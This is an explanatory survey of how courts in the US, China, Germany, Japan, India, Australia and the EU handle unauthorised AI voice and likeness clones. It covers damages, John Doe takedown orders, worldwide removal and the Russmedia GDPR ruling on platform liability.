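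The actors filed a new complaint three weeks after the ruling, and Lovo again asked Judge Oetken to dismiss the training claim, according to the case log in *lerhman v lovo* on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI litigation. Lovo filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026. Its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) invoked the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company and the enforcement of earlier judgments. Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788. Those liabilities can hardly include much for the actors, who were also suing on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo had used without permission.

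There was no sign by early December 2026 that the case had resumed. The actors can file a claim in the bankruptcy, but they would have to share what is left with other creditors. More than two and a half years after suing a company based in their own country, they have a useful ruling but have apparently received no money.

### Yin's voice in Beijing

Yin, a Chinese voice artist, made a recording for a media company, which owned the copyright in it. The media company gave the recording to a software company and allowed it to use and modify the data commercially. The software company built a product that could read any text aloud in Yin's voice, and a third company connected it to its own platform. Yin heard the voice in short videos, traced it to that platform and sued five companies involved in making and selling the product.

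The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Yin in April 2024. China's Civil Code extends its rules on likeness to a person's voice, and those rules require even a portrait's copyright owner to get the sitter's consent before publishing it. The media company could therefore own the recording without having the right to license the voice.

A person's right to their voice covers an AI voice if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can recognise that person from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Yin had asked for 600,000 yuan. According to a case summary published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the court put the loss at 250,000 yuan (about $34,500, as reported by China Daily) after considering the price of similar products and how often people had played this one. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay that sum jointly. The software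 company and the platform company both had to apologise, but the platform company owed no damages because it had paid a reasonable price for a product that it reasonably believed to be licensed.

Neither side appealed, according to ciplawyer.cn's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024). In May 2025 China's Supreme People's Court named the decision a "typical case", a signal to lower courts to follow it. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) loosely compares this designation to an American court marking a decision as precedential.

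A court in Chengdu had reached the opposite result in December 2024. A voice actor complained that an app's AI voice, "Meng Shuai", copied his own. He submitted four voiceprint reports with similarity scores of 88 to 95 per cent, while the company submitted two with scores of about 65 and 63 per cent. The judges gave the voiceprint evidence no weight, compared the voices by ear, and decided that the general public would not connect the AI voice with him. They added that he had to tolerate some similarity "within reasonable limits". The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk argues that this test would strip protection from actors who are not celebrities, because only people in the trade know their voices.

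The two claimants also faced different problems of proof. Yin's opponent admitted it had trained the voice only on Yin's recordings, just as Lovo had admitted where its voices came from. The Chengdu company said it had used open-source or licensed data, and the court did not make it disclose its sources. A claimant whose opponent denies cloning the voice may need the company's training records, which are harder to obtain if the company is abroad.

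### A dubbing actor's voice in Berlin

*Lehmann v. YouTube* (2024), a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the German case. The claimant, Manfred Lehmann, is the German dubbing voice of the actor Bruce Willis. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos that mocked the German government. Both videos ended by directing viewers to the YouTuber's online shop, which sold "woke zero" T-shirts. After a letter from Lehmann's lawyer, the YouTuber formally promised to stop using the voice but refused to pay for it.

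In August 2025 the regional court, LG Berlin II (2025), ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000 plus €1,155.80 in legal costs. He had argued that he merely chose a heroic-sounding synthetic voice that the software suggested, and that he had paid for the right to use it. The judges treated the AI voice like a human impersonator's, citing a 1989 German decision about an imitation of a dead comedian. They reasoned that many viewers would think Willis's dubbing actor had narrated the videos, and some viewers had named Lehmann in the comments. The YouTuber's payment to the tool operator was irrelevant because nothing suggested that Lehmann had licensed his voice to the operator.

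Under this test, Lehmann only had to show that the voice sounded like his and that the YouTuber had exploited the resemblance. He did not need to prove which recordings the software was trained on, a question the Chengdu court had left unresolved.

The court based the award on a notional licence fee, the sum that reasonable parties would have agreed for the same use. Lehmann did not have to show that he had lost work or would have accepted the job. A witness who had arranged Lehmann's bookings for years testified that Lehmann was Germany's most-booked advertising voice and that his fees for video advertising started at about €1,800 for limited use. The court accepted €2,000 per video because the channel was fairly large and the use had no time limit. It could not award more than Lehmann had asked for.

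A notional licence fee is easy to calculate but is a weak deterrent. Someone who clones a voice without asking pays only if the actor finds out and sues, and then pays roughly the price of a licence plus some legal costs.

### What the three laws cover

| | New York | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is protected** | Name, likeness and voice | Likeness and voice, as part of personal dignity | Name, image, voice and other features of personality |
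| **Commercial use required?** | Yes | No | Only for a licence fee |
| **Private people covered?** | Yes, if recognisable | Yes, if recognisable, though the Chengdu court in effect required fame | Yes |
| **How courts count damages** | Harm suffered, plus punitive damages for knowing use | Loss or the infringer's profit, which the court may estimate | Notional licence fee, or compensation for serious harm to dignity |
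| **After death** | 40 years, if the person lived in New York | Close relatives can sue | Heirs control commercial use for ten years |

New York's law is the narrowest of the three because Sections 50 and 51 cover only advertising and trade. They do not apply to an ex-partner who clones a woman's voice to humiliate her, with no commercial purpose.

Private individuals have rights under all three laws, but the compensation may be too small to justify a lawsuit. Dittl and Arndt stress in *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence* that the misuse of a voice can affect private individuals as well as public figures. Lehmann could call a witness who knew his fees, but the accountant in Madrid has never sold her voice, so a court might value a commercial licence for it at very little.

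### Replica statutes in other US states, and the gap in English law

Tennessee went further than New York with its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. The Act protects everyone's voice, including a simulation that listeners can readily attribute to a particular person. A person can be liable for knowingly publishing someone's voice or likeness without permission, even without a commercial purpose. The Act also covers companies that supply tools whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. A company like Lovo would probably argue that its primary purpose is ordinary narration and that most of its voices are licensed. The right lasts for at least ten years after death, and longer if the heirs keep using it commercially.

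California's statute on living people covers the knowing use of a voice or likeness in advertising or on products, with minimum damages of $750. Its courts also recognise a right against imitation. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court applying California law let Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which another singer imitated her. The ruling concerned the deliberate imitation of a widely known voice, so it would not obviously help Sage. California protects dead celebrities for 70 years, and since 2025 an unauthorised digital replica of one in a film or sound recording has carried minimum damages of $10,000.

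New York and California also regulate the contracts through which companies obtain voices. Under laws that took effect in January 2025, a clause that allows a digital replica to replace an actor's work is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the actor had no lawyer or union representation. These laws address the problem Yin had, where a company treats broad rights in a recording as permission to clone the speaker.

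The proposed NO FAKES Act would add a federal right to this patchwork of state laws. Claimants can already sue under several states' laws at once. *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts let musicians proceed with a proposed class action against Suno, an AI music app, under the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. The musicians object that users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist.

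The United Kingdom has no general right to one's image or voice, though campaigners want Parliament to create one. A claimant with a trade to protect can sue for passing off, as the singer Rihanna did in *Fenty v. Arcadia*. The racing driver Eddie Irvine had won an earlier case against a radio station that altered a photograph of him holding a mobile phone to show him holding a radio with the station's name on it. In 2003 the Court of Appeal awarded him £25,000 as a reasonable endorsement fee, a measure of damages similar to the one used in Berlin.

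Passing off is less certain to protect a voice. In *Sim v. Heinz* (1959), the actor Alastair Sim failed to get an interim order against a television commercial in which another actor imitated his voice, and the Court of Appeal left the question open. Lehmann might win in London today if viewers took the videos as his endorsement. A private person with no business reputation would have to rely on another law.

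### The harmless-looking clone

Suppose a publisher clones the accountant's voice from a conference talk and uses it to narrate a cookbook. The narration reveals nothing private, makes no false statement about her and would embarrass nobody, so the laws on publishing private facts, defamation and false light don't cover it. Yet she has lost the choice of whether others use her voice. German courts treat that choice as central to the personality right, and the Berlin judges relied on it when they held that a person may decide whether and on what terms others use her features commercially.

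A voice clone clearly injures a professional by taking paid work. A sceptic would call the injury slight for the accountant if she never wanted to sell her voice, so her better argument concerns later uses. Oetken observed that a working clone, allegedly made from a snippet of audio, can be used to say anything, indefinitely. A company could use her clone to narrate a cookbook today and a political advertisement next year, and she would have little chance of stopping the second use if the law allowed the first.

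The argument has less force in Europe, where privacy law includes data protection. The Berlin court remarked that Lehmann would also win if using an AI-generated voice counted as processing his personal data, because he had not consented and his interests outweighed the YouTuber's.

A right this broad can also restrict speech. New York's courts limit Sections 50 and 51 to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, so the sections do not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. Lovo did not raise that defence, and a company selling narration would have struggled to succeed with it. The YouTuber in Lehmann's case would have had a much better chance in New York, since his videos criticised a government.

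German courts weigh the two sides' interests case by case. The Berlin judges accepted that the videos were partly satirical, but the satire was aimed at the government, not at Lehmann or Willis. The YouTuber had used a famous voice to attract viewers to his shop, and he could still make the same political points in another voice. He had also failed to label the voice as AI-generated. This reasoning is persuasive for a channel that sells T-shirts. It would be less so for a satirist who earns only advertising revenue, because almost any popular video could then count as commercial.

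### Whether existing rights are enough

Courts in New York, Beijing and Berlin dealt with cloned voices under general rights in a person's identity, without a special statute on voice cloning. China's Civil Code came closest to one, because its rules on likeness expressly cover falsification by information technology. In September 2026 a Tokyo court also recognised a right in one's voice, for the first time in Japan, in a case brought by the anime actor Kenjiro Tsuda (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*). An anonymous TikTok account had used a voice like his in more than 180 videos. The judge held that exploiting the commercial appeal of his voice infringed his publicity rights.

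These rulings are good evidence that countries with a personality or publicity right can apply it to clones without a new statute, but much weaker evidence that existing rights give people an adequate remedy. Tsuda lost his claim for deletion because the videos were already gone from TikTok, including its servers, according to *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed* (Amber V, 2026). Lehmann recovered a modest fee nearly two years after his lawyer's first letter. Yin received the largest award, but the Chengdu actor got nothing on a similar complaint. All were professionals with recognisable voices, and a private person would usually have less proof and a smaller claim.

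The American ruling would still have helped the actors if Lovo had been based in Tallinn. Oetken found enough use in New York because Lovo had customers there and had not excluded the state from its online marketing. A foreign company that sold the clones to New Yorkers would meet the same test, and those sales would also give the court a basis for jurisdiction. The actors would then need an Estonian court to collect the money. They might also have had more trouble identifying the person behind the anonymous Fiverr account, since Lovo's own lawyers identified the user as an employee.

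Even if the software company in Yin's case had been foreign, the media company in China would still have been jointly liable for the 250,000 yuan. A foreigner cloned by a Chinese company could also sue in the company's home courts, as Meta did in Hong Kong. For online violations of personality rights, Chinese conflict-of-laws rules apply the law of the victim's habitual residence. If the woman in Madrid sued in Beijing, the court would therefore apply Spanish law, which protects the voice against unauthorised commercial use.

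Lehmann sued the tool operator's customer, so the operator's location did not matter. Of the tactics used in these cases, this is the most useful for someone cloned by a foreign company, provided a business or creator nearby has used the clone. German law makes such a user pay for what he gained even if he believed the tool had a licence, but in the Beijing case the platform company did not have to pay because it had acted in good faith.

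The tactic fails if the user is also abroad. Had the YouTuber lived in Ohio, he could have tried to block Lehmann's judgment under the SPEECH Act, which stops US courts from enforcing certain foreign judgments about speech. Lehmann would have answered that he was claiming an unpaid fee, not damages for defamation. But the Berlin court also found that viewers might think he supported the videos, which could damage his reputation, and an American lawyer would cite that finding to argue that the judgment was really about false light. With €4,000 at stake, Lehmann would have had little reason to pay to litigate the issue.

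## India's orders against unknown cloners and the worldwide reach of removal orders

Film stars in India usually ask for an order that makes hosts remove clones within days, and they can get it before anyone knows who made the clones. This is quicker than the remedy in Berlin, where Manfred Lehmann waited nearly two years for €4,000. Lawyers call an order against unknown defendants a John Doe order, and Indian court papers often call the unknown person Ashok Kumar.

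### A right made by judges

No Indian statute defines personality rights, as SCC Online's *Me, Myself and AI* (2025) points out, so judges have based them on older law. In 1994, in a dispute over a prisoner's life story, the Supreme Court held that privacy is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. It also held that using a person's name or likeness without consent can violate their privacy, even outside advertising. In 2017 the Court confirmed that privacy is a fundamental right. Passing off, which India took from English law, covers false endorsements.

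Justice Prathiba Singh applied this mixture to AI in the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kapoor versus Simply Life India & Ors* (2023). Kapoor, an actor, complained of fake pornographic videos, AI images that merged his face with those of well-known actresses, and T-shirts bearing his catchphrase "Jhakaas", Marathi slang for "fantastic". Singh reasoned that endorsements are a major source of a celebrity's livelihood and that the misuse also harmed Kapoor's privacy and dignity. She accepted that the law protects news, satire and genuine criticism of famous people, but held that such speech becomes illegal when it "crosses a line" and tarnishes someone's personality, without specifying where that line is.

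In 2024 the Bombay High Court extended liability for violating personality rights to the companies behind cloning tools. The singer Arijit Singh had sued over software that could convert any voice into his. *The Digital Persona* (Nayak, 2026) quotes the court's holding that merely making such a tool available without the celebrity's permission violates personality rights. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers a tool only if its primary purpose is unauthorised cloning. The quoted passage has no such limit, so it could cover a general voice tool that happens to offer one singer's voice.

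Many more celebrities then obtained orders. In 2025 the Bombay court granted them to the singer Asha Bhosle and the actors Akshay Kumar and Suniel Shetty, and the Delhi court granted them to Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and her husband Abhishek Bachchan.

### One order, step by step

Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, an actress and former Miss World, obtained her order on 9 September 2025. The Delhi High Court's *Aishwarya Rai Bachchan versus Aishwaryaworld.com & Ors* (2025) records how it worked:

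1. She filed a commercial suit and asked for urgent protection. The judge excused her from the mediation that normally comes first, and from giving two government departments advance notice.
2. She sued thirteen defendants. They included a website posing as her official one, T-shirt sellers, a chatbot that made sexual remarks in her name, two YouTube channels with deepfakes of her, and Google, which owns YouTube. The two departments were there only to carry out the court's orders. Defendant 13 was John Doe.
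3. Her lawyers attached three lists of links, one for an online marketplace, one for Google and one for the departments.
4. The judge found that she had a good initial case and would suffer irreparable harm without an order. Only Google's lawyers had appeared for the defence.
5. He banned all the alleged infringers, named and unnamed, from using her name, image or likeness through AI or any other technology.
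6. Google and the marketplace had 72 hours from notice to remove the links on their lists. The departments had seven days to have the links on theirs blocked.
7. Google and the marketplace also had seven days to give the court the uploaders' names, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP logs, in a sealed or password-protected file.

The woman in Madrid would have to apply separately to a US court to get similar records from an American platform. Courts in Delhi order removal and disclosure together, and the claimant can then add the people identified in the records to the suit.

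Makers repost clones under new addresses, so a fixed list of links soon goes out of date. Indian judges have dealt with this in several ways. In the Kapoor case, the government had to block the 44 listed links and any others that carried pornographic videos of him. Under "dynamic" orders, the claimant can send in new links later without a fresh ruling on each one. A third method makes the host look for copies. In a case brought by the spiritual teacher Sadhguru, the judge told Google to try to remove identical or similar content with its own technology, so that Sadhguru would not have to keep searching for it, according to LawStreet (2025). This amounts to a stay-down duty, which requires a host to keep removed content from reappearing. Google could file an affidavit if it had technical objections.

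### Links, deadlines and money

The number of links and the time allowed vary widely:

| Claimant | Links | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anil Kapoor, September 2023 | 44 | Immediate removal |
| Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, September 2025 | Three lists | 72 hours for hosts, seven days for government blocking |
| Janhvi Kapoor, August 2026 | 552, out of 6,884 requested | Three weeks |
| Khushi Kapoor, August 2026 | About 170 requested | 36 hours |

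Nobody seems to have published figures on how quickly hosts obey removal orders. The cricketer Abhishek Sharma's case suggests that some do not wait for one. By the hearing on 9 July 2026, hosts had taken down several of the posts he had complained about. ANI's *Delhi HC Summons in Abhishek Sharma Personality Rights Case* (2026) reported that Meta's lawyer told the judge only two links remained on its platforms and agreed to remove them. Prokerala's *Delhi HC to pass interim order protecting cricketer Abhishek Sharma's personality rights* (2026) reported that Amazon, which had listings using his likeness, wanted a court order first.

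There seems to be no public record of damages paid in any of these cases. Most never reach a decision on damages, because the interim order already gives the celebrity what he or she wants. Kumar (2026), in *[Part II] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, describes a body of law with no trials, in which defendants rarely contest the order and hearings are repeatedly postponed. The actor Vivek Oberoi's lawyer withdrew from his suit for lack of instructions and nobody now appears for him, but his original order still stands.

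A few suits have reached a final decree. The Delhi High Court decreed the actor Arjun Kapoor's suit in October 2026 (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Decrees Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Suit*). Amitabh Bachchan obtained his decree on 5 November, four years after his interim order and after settling with four entities (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Delhi high court permanently protects actor Amitabh Bachchan's personality rights*). His decree also binds unidentified people.

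### Judges start to narrow the orders

A judge who hears only the celebrity's side can easily ban too much. Of the 44 links in Anil Kapoor's list, two led to pornographic sites, about 20 to sellers of merchandise such as posters and face masks, and others to GIFs, a fan forum and a blog. Passing off and publicity rights may well cover the merchandise, but a forum post raises different questions, and no one was at the hearing to argue them.

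In August 2026 Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court began asking claimants to specify what they objected to. In *Janhvi Kapoor versus Ashok Kumar/John Doe and Ors* (2026), the actress Janhvi Kapoor wanted 6,884 links removed. He called her claims "over-broad" and refused a blanket order. He ordered the removal of 552 links that looked plainly pornographic and told her lawyers to sort the material into three groups: pornography, direct commercial use of her personality, and indirect promotion of goods. The same day, another judge was due to hear the actress Khushi Kapoor, who had the same lawyer, but nobody appeared for her. The next morning her side asked for the removal of about 170 links, and Kumar, in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, suspects that the lawyer had learned from the first hearing.

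Bhambhani had already limited an order for Alakh Pandey, who founded an online education company, to sexually vulgar content, unlicensed commercial use and impersonation. He warned that people must not use personality rights to hide wrongdoing or suppress parody. In the case of Aaradhya Bachchan, Aishwarya's daughter, he granted no new relief and asked whether fake news or defamation violates any intellectual property right.

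Other judges have continued to grant wide orders. Khushi Kapoor's order covered her name, image, likeness and persona in general terms. But according to Akila News (2026), a Gujarati news site, Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav ruled in Abhishek Sharma's case on 23 November 2026 that a claimant cannot combine different complaints under "personality rights" to get a blanket injunction. He found five kinds of complaint in the suit, involving separate interests such as reputation, privacy and commercial value. The same judge had granted the actress Kriti Sanon an interim order in October, so he was not rejecting the remedy itself.

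This narrowing would hardly affect someone shown in an intimate deepfake, since Bhambhani acted on that category at once. It matters more for harmless-looking clones and for mockery. If claimants have to name a separate wrong for each group of links, they will need more evidence and the remedy will be slower. That seems a fair trade-off when the people affected by the order are unknown and cannot respond.

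### Whether people who are not famous get such orders

Nearly all the known claimants are actors, singers and athletes. The others tend to be prominent too, like the businessman Sanjiv Goenka, who obtained an order in April 2026 (King Stubb & Kasiva, *Personality Rights in the Digital Age*, 2026). Fame also helps legally. The judge in Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's case relied on her goodwill and on the public's trust in brands she endorses, which a claimant who isn't famous would lack.

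Cost is the larger obstacle. Nayak objects that each person has to start a separate lawsuit, which is slow and expensive. According to Kumar, claimants often value their suits just above the 20 million rupee (roughly $200,000) threshold for filing directly in the Delhi High Court. A private person would struggle to justify valuing her likeness that highly, though she could sue in a lower court.

An ordinary person has a better chance with a claim based on privacy. In 2021 Bhambhani heard a petition from a woman whose photographs an unknown person had copied from her private Facebook and Instagram accounts onto a foreign pornographic site. The photographs were not obscene in themselves, and she was not famous. He ordered the photographs removed within 24 hours and told search engines to stop listing them anywhere in the world and to use automated tools to find identical copies. He also allowed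 her to report further links. Her petition rested on the constitution and criminal law, so she did not have to show what her likeness was worth.

The Delhi court made a similar order in 2025 for a plaintiff whose name it removed from the record, which makes it hard to tell whether the plaintiff was famous. The court barred eight social media accounts and 19 pornographic sites from sharing explicit images of the plaintiff, and gave X and Meta 15 days to identify the account holders. Such orders may be more common than they appear, since victims have good reason to stay anonymous. But few people could bring even a simple case to a High Court.

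India's constitutional right to life and liberty protects every person, not only citizens, so a foreigner could also ask for such an order. The woman in Madrid would need some link to India, such as the clone's maker or audience being there.

### India's three-hour deadline

Since 20 February 2026, India's amended IT Rules have required hosts to obey a removal direction from a court or the government within three hours instead of 36, according to Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026). The amendment also requires labels on AI-generated content, but *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) notes that the shorter deadlines apply to all content.

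The change to the rules on individual complaints is more useful for most victims. Hosts must now act within two hours, instead of 24, when someone complains of an image that shows them nude or in a sexual act, or that impersonates them, including a morphed image. The person can complain without hiring a lawyer or going to court, and does not need to be famous.

Critics say the short deadlines will cause hosts to remove lawful speech. A host risks its safe harbour if it misses the deadline but loses little by removing a lawful post. SabrangIndia says the amendment ties the safe harbour more closely to active compliance. Three hours is too short for a lawyer to judge whether a video is satire, especially if the notice arrives at night, so a cautious host will remove the video before reviewing it.

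The objection is strongest for government notices, because no judge has looked at the content and an official may simply dislike being mocked. It is weaker for a court order that lists the links, but strong again for a dynamic order, which lets the claimant pick new links that no judge has seen. A host that treats a new link as part of the order will have three hours to decide. Meta's lawyer raised a similar concern in Abhishek Sharma's case. He argued that stretching personality rights to all adverse content could require hosts to "clean up the internet", according to ANI's *Delhi HC on Abhishek Sharma's Personality Rights Suit* (2026).

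The two-hour rule is easier to defend for intimate deepfakes than for impersonation. Few people lose anything when a host removes an intimate deepfake in haste, but a hurried moderator can mistake a parody account for impersonation. Judges do not seem convinced that every case needs such speed. Six months after the amendment took effect, the court still allowed 36 hours in Khushi Kapoor's case and three weeks in Janhvi Kapoor's.

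### Which countries an order covers

The judge in Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's case told Google to "take down, remove, and disable" the listed videos, but he did not say in which countries. A government block affects only people who use Indian internet providers. Google could delete a video everywhere or geo-block it, which would hide it only from users in certain countries. If Google geo-blocks the videos only in India, viewers in Dubai and London can still watch them.

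Five rulings, none of them about a clone, set out the possible answers:

| Case | Content | Reach of the order |
|---|---|---|
| *Google v. Equustek* (Canada, 2017) | Search results for a company selling disputed products | Worldwide |
| *Google v. CNIL* (EU, 2019) | Search results about private individuals | EU-wide; member states may go further |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (EU, 2019) | Insults to a politician | Worldwide orders allowed |
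| *Swami Ramdev v. Facebook* (India, 2019) | Videos repeating claims from a banned book | Worldwide for uploads from India, otherwise India only |
| *eSafety v. X Corp* (Australia, 2024) | Video of a stabbing | Worldwide order refused |

A court had barred the publication of passages from a book about Ramdev, a yoga teacher and businessman, and videos repeating them then appeared online. Facebook, Google and Twitter offered to hide the videos from users in India. Justice Prathiba Singh, who later decided Anil Kapoor's case, thought this was not enough, because people in India could get around the block. She ordered the companies to remove worldwide the videos uploaded from India, and to block access in India to those uploaded from abroad. Facebook appealed the order.

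Her test makes some sense because it gives India control over what people in India put online, but it does little for someone cloned from abroad. If someone in Manila uploads a deepfake of an Indian actress, she can get it blocked only in India, though her loss is the same as if it had been uploaded from Mumbai. Someone in Mumbai could also use a VPN to make an upload appear to come from Manila.

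France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for removing results about individuals only from its European sites. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires a search engine to remove such results for users in the EU, and to seriously discourage those users from reaching the results by other means, but does not require worldwide removal. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court later cancelled the fine.

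In the second case, a Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The Court held that a national court may order a host to remove the post, identical posts, and posts with an equivalent meaning if they are so similar to the original that the host does not have to assess them independently. The order may apply worldwide, within the limits of international law, but the Court did not specify those limits. A Madrid court could therefore order Facebook's Irish company to remove a clone worldwide and block new copies.

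### For and against worldwide orders

The practical case for a worldwide order is that people can still see geo-blocked content. A colleague of the woman in Madrid can use a VPN, or watch the video on a business trip to New York and describe it when he gets home. If she has family in Argentina, a block that covers Spain doesn't stop them from watching it.

The Supreme Court of Canada accepted an argument like this by seven votes to two. Equustek, a technology company, had sued a former distributor for relabelling its products and using its trade secrets. The distributor left the province and kept selling online. Google removed hundreds of the distributor's pages from google.ca, but most of the sales were to buyers outside Canada, and the distributor kept moving its pages to new addresses. The majority held that the injunction would work only if it applied wherever Google operated. Google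 could not name a country where obeying the order would break the law, and the majority said it could ask for the order to be changed if it found one.

The best argument for worldwide removal of intimate deepfakes is that hardly any country protects a right to publish them, so a Spanish court's order would seldom override another country's choice. Worldwide orders against insults are more likely to do so. Americans may legally call a politician a corrupt oaf, and if an Austrian court could have those words removed worldwide, it would be deciding what Americans may read about politics. Any country could claim the same power, including those that ban criticism of their king or army, and everyone would then be left with the strictest law on each subject.

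Australia's Federal Court took this objection seriously in a case about a real video. In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner, the regulator that later won the Rotondo case, ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack, but X blocked them only in Australia. The regulator wanted them removed worldwide because Australians with VPNs could still see them, and it won a temporary order.

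In May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps" to keep the material from users in Australia, and he accepted that worldwide removal would be the most effective way to do so. But it would also let an Australian regulator decide what people in every other country could see. He thought Parliament could not have meant that by "reasonable", given the respect that countries owe one another's laws. The regulator dropped the case in June.

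Kennett's reasoning does not rule out worldwide removal of a clone. News footage of an attack has some public value, and countries differ over whether to show it. A court might well find it reasonable to remove an intimate deepfake everywhere, because it has no such value. Geo-blocking is a sensible compromise for satire or a disputed advertisement, although people in other countries can still see the clone.

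### How US courts have answered

Google challenged the Canadian order in a federal court in California, which ruled in its favour in 2017. Equustek did not appear. The judge held that Section 230 protected Google, and that forcing it to remove links to other people's material would threaten free speech online. He barred Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States. Google then asked the Canadian court to cancel the order. The court refused in 2018 because the American ruling did not require Google to list the pages, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking US law.

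A federal judge in Florida avoided ruling on the conflict in February 2025. The video site Rumble and Donald Trump's media company had asked her to block a Brazilian Supreme Court judge's orders to remove accounts. She found that nobody had served the orders through the proper treaty channels or tried to enforce them in the United States. The companies therefore did not have to comply, and there was nothing to block yet.

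US courts have refused to help enforce such orders but have not forbidden companies to obey them. The SPEECH Act works the same way for foreign defamation judgments. Expert evidence in the X case was that an American court would be very unlikely to enforce a worldwide order from Australia.

The effect of a Spanish court's removal order would therefore depend on what the host has to lose in Europe. Facebook has an Irish company, European advertisers and a great deal of money that European courts can reach. A pornographic site run from outside Europe may have none of these, in which case a Spanish judge could do little more than order Spanish internet providers to block it.

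## The Russmedia ruling and the use of data protection law against foreign companies

A host that promptly removes a clone after a complaint can usually rely on a safe harbour if the cloned person sues for damages. In Europe, data protection law may remove that defence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places duties on every controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *Russmedia* that a website can be a controller of the personal data in its users' posts. The case involved real photographs and no AI, but the harm resembled that of many clones because someone had published a sexual lie about a recognisable woman.

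### A false advertisement in Romania

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classifieds site, stating that a woman was offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number without her consent. She complained to the site's owner, Russmedia Digital, which removed the advertisement within an hour. By then it had also appeared on other websites, where it remained online, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025).

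The woman sued Russmedia, and a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000 for non-material damage, meaning harm such as distress rather than lost money. A second court overturned the award because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host. On further appeal, she argued that the GDPR applied independently of the EU's hosting rules and that Russmedia had played an active part in managing and spreading what its users published (Korpisaari, 2026). The Cluj Court of Appeal asked the Court of Justice how the two sets of rules fit together.

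Russmedia acted within an hour of the woman's complaint. Few hosts respond that quickly under notice and takedown, but she still lost control of her photographs. She could win only if the company had a duty to act before she complained.

### Why Russmedia was responsible

The Court held that Russmedia was a controller jointly with the unknown advertiser. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, sets out the reasoning in the HmbBfDI's *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026). Several facts counted against the company:

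- It used the advertisements for its own commercial purposes, beyond providing a service to the advertiser.
- Its terms of service gave it wide rights over whatever users posted.
- It decided how the site presented, classified and ranked advertisements, and for how long.
- It let people advertise anonymously, which made it easier to publish someone else's data without consent.

A controller has to be able to show that it complies with the GDPR, so the Court asked what Russmedia should have done in advance. The answer depends on the kind of data. Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive data, including information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life. The operative part of the judgment, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), an entry in the database of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, requires a marketplace to take three steps before it publishes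 an advertisement:

1. Identify whether the advertisement contains sensitive data.
2. If it does, check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe.
3. If not, refuse to publish it, unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception in Article 9 applies.

These steps rule out anonymous advertising of this kind, because a site must know who the advertiser is to compare them with the person in the photographs. The Court also reasoned that joint controllers cannot remain anonymous to each other.

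The marketplace must also take technical and organisational measures to stop other sites from copying advertisements that contain sensitive data. No such measure seems likely to work reliably, since anyone can take a screenshot.

Russmedia's last defence was the safe harbour in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. The directive excludes questions covered by EU data protection law, so the Court held that a company cannot use the safe harbour to excuse a breach of its GDPR duties. The safe harbour still covers other claims. If the woman had sued only for defamation, Russmedia's quick removal might have protected it. A lawyer for someone cloned in the EU therefore has a strong reason to include a GDPR claim.

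### Whether the ruling covers social networks

The judgment concerns advertisements on an online marketplace, whereas the clone of the woman in Madrid is on a social platform. Woods (2025) treats *Russmedia* as a case about the non-consensual use of someone's image and notes that commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment* urges caution because the case combined a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and an operator that the Court considered a controller. The law firm Linklaters thinks the same reasoning could apply to ordinary posts about other people. Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) argues that nobody can now lawfully run a site for user-generated content in the EU.

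*Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (Keller, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find limits to the ruling. Daphne Keller, a platform regulation specialist at Stanford and a former Google lawyer, wants courts to narrow it but finds none of the seven arguments entirely convincing on its own.

Russmedia's terms let it copy, modify and translate users' advertisements, pass them to partners, and delete them without a valid reason. Most platforms need similar rights to run their services, except the right to delete content without a valid reason, and the European Commission told the Court that the terms were not unusual.

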